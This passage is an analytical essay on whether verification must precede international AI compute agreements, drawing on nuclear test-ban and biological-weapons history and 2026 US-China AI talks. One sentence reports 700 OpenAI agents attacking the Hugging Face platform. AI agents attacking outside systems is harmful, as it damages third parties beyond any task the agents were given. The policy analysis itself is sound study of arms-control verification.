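In 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect a treaty limit on the yield of nuclear tests, although the treaty was not yet in force. Washington accused Moscow of probable violations in the 1980s. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty took effect in 1990, with new rules for checking yields. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the experiment as a precedent and consider verification research suitable for rivals to work on together.

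A different group, made up of seismologists from both blocs, began meeting in Geneva in 1976 to design a worldwide monitoring network for a complete ban. They later ran three large trials of the network. Governments didn't start serious negotiations until 1994, after the Cold War, and because of the scientists' work they didn't have to design a network from scratch. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, and most of the permanent stations were built after that.

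The network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But the US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Twenty years of technical preparation made it possible to write a treaty, but that wasn't enough to get every government to ratify it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972, states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use. It therefore expected to lose little if others cheated, which weakened the first step of the argument for verification in this case.

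The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

Adding verification later proved very hard. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for more than six years, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections could expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories and still fail to catch cheats. This was the same conflict between detection and disclosure, and signing the treaty first had not resolved it.

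The Biological Weapons Convention helped make biological weapons disreputable. That stigma may be valuable, but a government that had signed a compute limit would want more than damage to its rival's reputation if the rival broke the limit.

### Invented, installed or agreed

People who say that verification must come first may mean that someone has to have invented a method, that technicians have to have installed the equipment, or that the two sides have to have agreed on the rules. The historical cases differ on all three:

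| Agreement | Did a method exist at signature? | Did the text set rules for checking? | Was the equipment in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | No | Yes, each side's own |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Only a complaints procedure | No |
| 150-kiloton test limit, 1974 | Yes, but imprecise | Limited data exchange | Each side's own seismometers |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Mostly | Yes, including inspections | Not all of it |
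| Complete test ban, 1996 | Yes, after large trials | Yes | Partly |

The demand that equipment be installed before a treaty has the least support, because technicians usually can't install monitoring devices on a rival's territory until a treaty or some smaller agreement permits it. Sometimes the equipment can even be invented after the treaty is agreed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts developed the radiation detectors for the 1987 missile treaty while implementing it. But they were solving one difficult problem within a treaty whose other verification methods were already clear.

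The case for agreeing on the rules first is much stronger. The 1963 dispute over inspections for underground nuclear tests was about how many visits each side would allow, and the 1972 biological weapons treaty left inspections unsettled, which gave later negotiators little leverage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, make verification a key part of its text because the parties don't trust each other. Their fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't monitor, so the treaty wouldn't have to wait for every verification tool.

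Whether verification has to come before a compute agreement depends on what the parties promise. Governments could sign a rule on declaring and counting chips now, because inspectors already know how to count machines. But nobody has shown that existing methods can verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP per model if a state is determined to evade it. The parties could agree to both at once and let the compute limit take effect only after joint tests of the verification equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly distinguishes agreements that states could verify with existing hardware from those that need major investment first.

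### Sacks, Amodei and the request for tools

In 2026 American officials and AI developers publicly discussed this question. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is consistent with the view that the tools have to be invented before a treaty, but it doesn't show that they would support a treaty once the tools existed.

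Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also said that a joint speed limit would probably be very difficult. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

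His proposal also included independent evaluators who would work inside AI companies during model training. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing right to watch training. These evaluators could give each government better evidence about its own companies, but a rival government would still have to decide whether to believe the evaluators.

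David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, rejected the idea of a deal. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, contrasting AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry. He also said China had already refused to slow down.

The contrast with the Cold War is too simple, because those governments couldn't verify everything either, and they limited the 1963 test ban to the kinds of nuclear test they could check. Sacks may have meant that verification is impossible, which would make research on it a waste of money, or that it isn't ready yet, which would be a good reason to fund that research. The evidence from known data centres suggests that verification is possible but not ready, although it may prove impossible for well-hidden clusters.

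Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, also wanted the other side to go first. It said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked equally well on its own companies.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Washington issued no parallel statement at first. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had set up the dialogue, and he proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

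Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the system as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The American trade representative said that the talks excluded export controls on chips, the issue Beijing has most wanted to reopen. The United States therefore could not use the talks to offer China access to chips, one of the few things it could give in return for inspections.

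Both governments announced the incident channel on 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the channel was still not operating in mid-November, and senior officials relied mainly on direct contact. Bessent said the next talks would cover how to issue warnings and share methods for testing advanced AI systems.

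Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to China's official account, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour and was the leaders' third of the year, with another expected in Miami in December.

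Bessent also said in November that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This resembles a November 2024 agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on the 2024 agreement with official talks about military AI.

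None of these commitments has a formal verification procedure, and they differ in how much the other side could find out anyway:

| Commitment | What the other side could check |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Almost nothing, because it depends on secret procedures |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (2026) | Almost nothing, for the same reason |
| Notification of serious AI incidents (2026) | Incidents that have an outside victim or that someone makes public |
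| Continued dialogue on AI (2026) | Whether officials attend the meetings |

If the governments agreed on shared tests, these would be the easiest to check, because each could run the other's test and see whether it worked. Neither government has accepted a limit on compute, so there is nothing yet to verify with chip counts or network taps.

The notification pledge has a more basic problem, because a government can report only what it knows. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, and that the White House accord doesn't require them to notify regulators. The main American federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has wider powers over its companies but spreads them across several agencies,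 some of which lack technical staff.

When AI agents attack another company, as 700 OpenAI agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the victim can report it. But if a model caused trouble only inside its developer's own network, the rival government would probably never learn that the incident had gone unreported. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* cites mistrust, competition and the absence of private companies from the arrangement as reasons to doubt that either country will use the alert system.

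### A joint paper on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of American, Chinese and European authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the two countries could verify. They wrote it for the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. They begin with lessons from past cooperation and then ask how negotiators could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could test the claim that "this cluster trained no model above 10^26 FLOP", but not a goal as broad as "keep AI safe".

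Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that they regard as complementary. The approaches differ mainly in the source of their evidence. Oversight-based verification depends on people or institutions with access to a developer, such as inspectors and evaluators. Proof-based verification could include cryptographic evidence about a particular calculation. Infrastructure-based verification would include equipment in chips, networks and data centres.

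Combining them makes sense because each has different gaps, but even together they would probably miss a cluster in an undeclared building.

The paper acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. It recommends research that both sides can trust, to prepare for more capable systems that may need more ambitious agreements. This is a modest version of putting verification first, in which researchers develop the tools while diplomats talk. The Geneva seismologists worked in a similar way, but they had an official mandate. Shih and colleagues would still need such a mandate before anyone could test equipment in a working American or Chinese data centre.

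### Whether political will comes first

Critics of the tools-first argument say that political will has to come first, because governments that badly want an agreement will pay for the technology and accept intrusive inspections until it is ready. Without that will, governments can always demand better tools. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement, and that acknowledging a shared risk would be enough to create political space.

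The test-ban history strongly supports this view. The difference between three inspections and seven in 1963 was mainly political, and the monitoring network for the complete ban had to wait for the Cold War to end. Coe and Vaynman's model also supports it, because in the model a deal that both sides value more needs less monitoring.

But better monitoring can also create political will. Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range nuclear weapons, a proposed freeze in the 1960s and the SALT I agreement of 1972. SALT I succeeded after governments had become more confident they could check compliance without inspections. Ansari quotes Baker's argument that, with certain preparations, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the nuclear arms control states have already managed.

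Governments have good reason not to wait for a treaty, because a demonstration network gateway would be cheap and they can pay for one without committing themselves to an agreement. Secure chips would take years to go into production and replace older ones. If governments start only when they want an agreement, they may want it urgently and have to rely on the crudest methods.

### Pledges that need less checking

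Another objection is that imperfect verification is often good enough. Coe and Vaynman give the example of limiting a state to 100 nuclear weapons, which needs less monitoring than limiting it to zero. One hidden bomb matters much more if the other side has none. American officials in the 1980s used a similar standard, "effective" verification, which meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

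An article from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that Russia broke several arms control agreements without gaining a clear military advantage, partly because the United States monitored it and could respond in time. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

Partial checks are good enough for an AI agreement if the violations they miss are too small to defeat its purpose. Hiding 20,000 chips may not matter much in a contest over total computing power, but it could defeat a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

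Some pledges need no check on the rival. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that each country would share its tests and safeguards, but neither would make its measures conditional on the other's. A country that improves the security of its own models benefits even if its rival does nothing. This seems a sensible way to start, but it can't produce a compute limit that each country would accept only if the other did too.

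### Leaks and false confidence

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could misuse verification mechanisms and that publications could guide evaders. For example, a paper that explains which disguises defeat a power sensor would help a cheating operator as well as the sensor's designers. But keeping all such work secret would be worse, because a rival would have no reason to trust equipment that outsiders had never tried to defeat.

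Joint research could also leak information about chips, data centres or models. Researchers can reduce this risk by working on older hardware and openly available models, as many already do. That is enough for early experiments, but they will eventually have to test the equipment on a real frontier cluster, where a leak could harm the owner.

False confidence may be the more serious danger. Inspectors could report for years that every declared data centre had complied, and politicians might take this as proof that the whole country had. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a large violation can continue after a country signs a treaty, and a treaty that put impressive equipment at the wrong sites could be just as misleading. Governments could reduce this risk by stating how large a violation their methods might miss, much as American officials did with their seismic estimates.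 The United States and the Soviet Union then had a specific error to reduce, and they set off two nuclear explosions to help do so.
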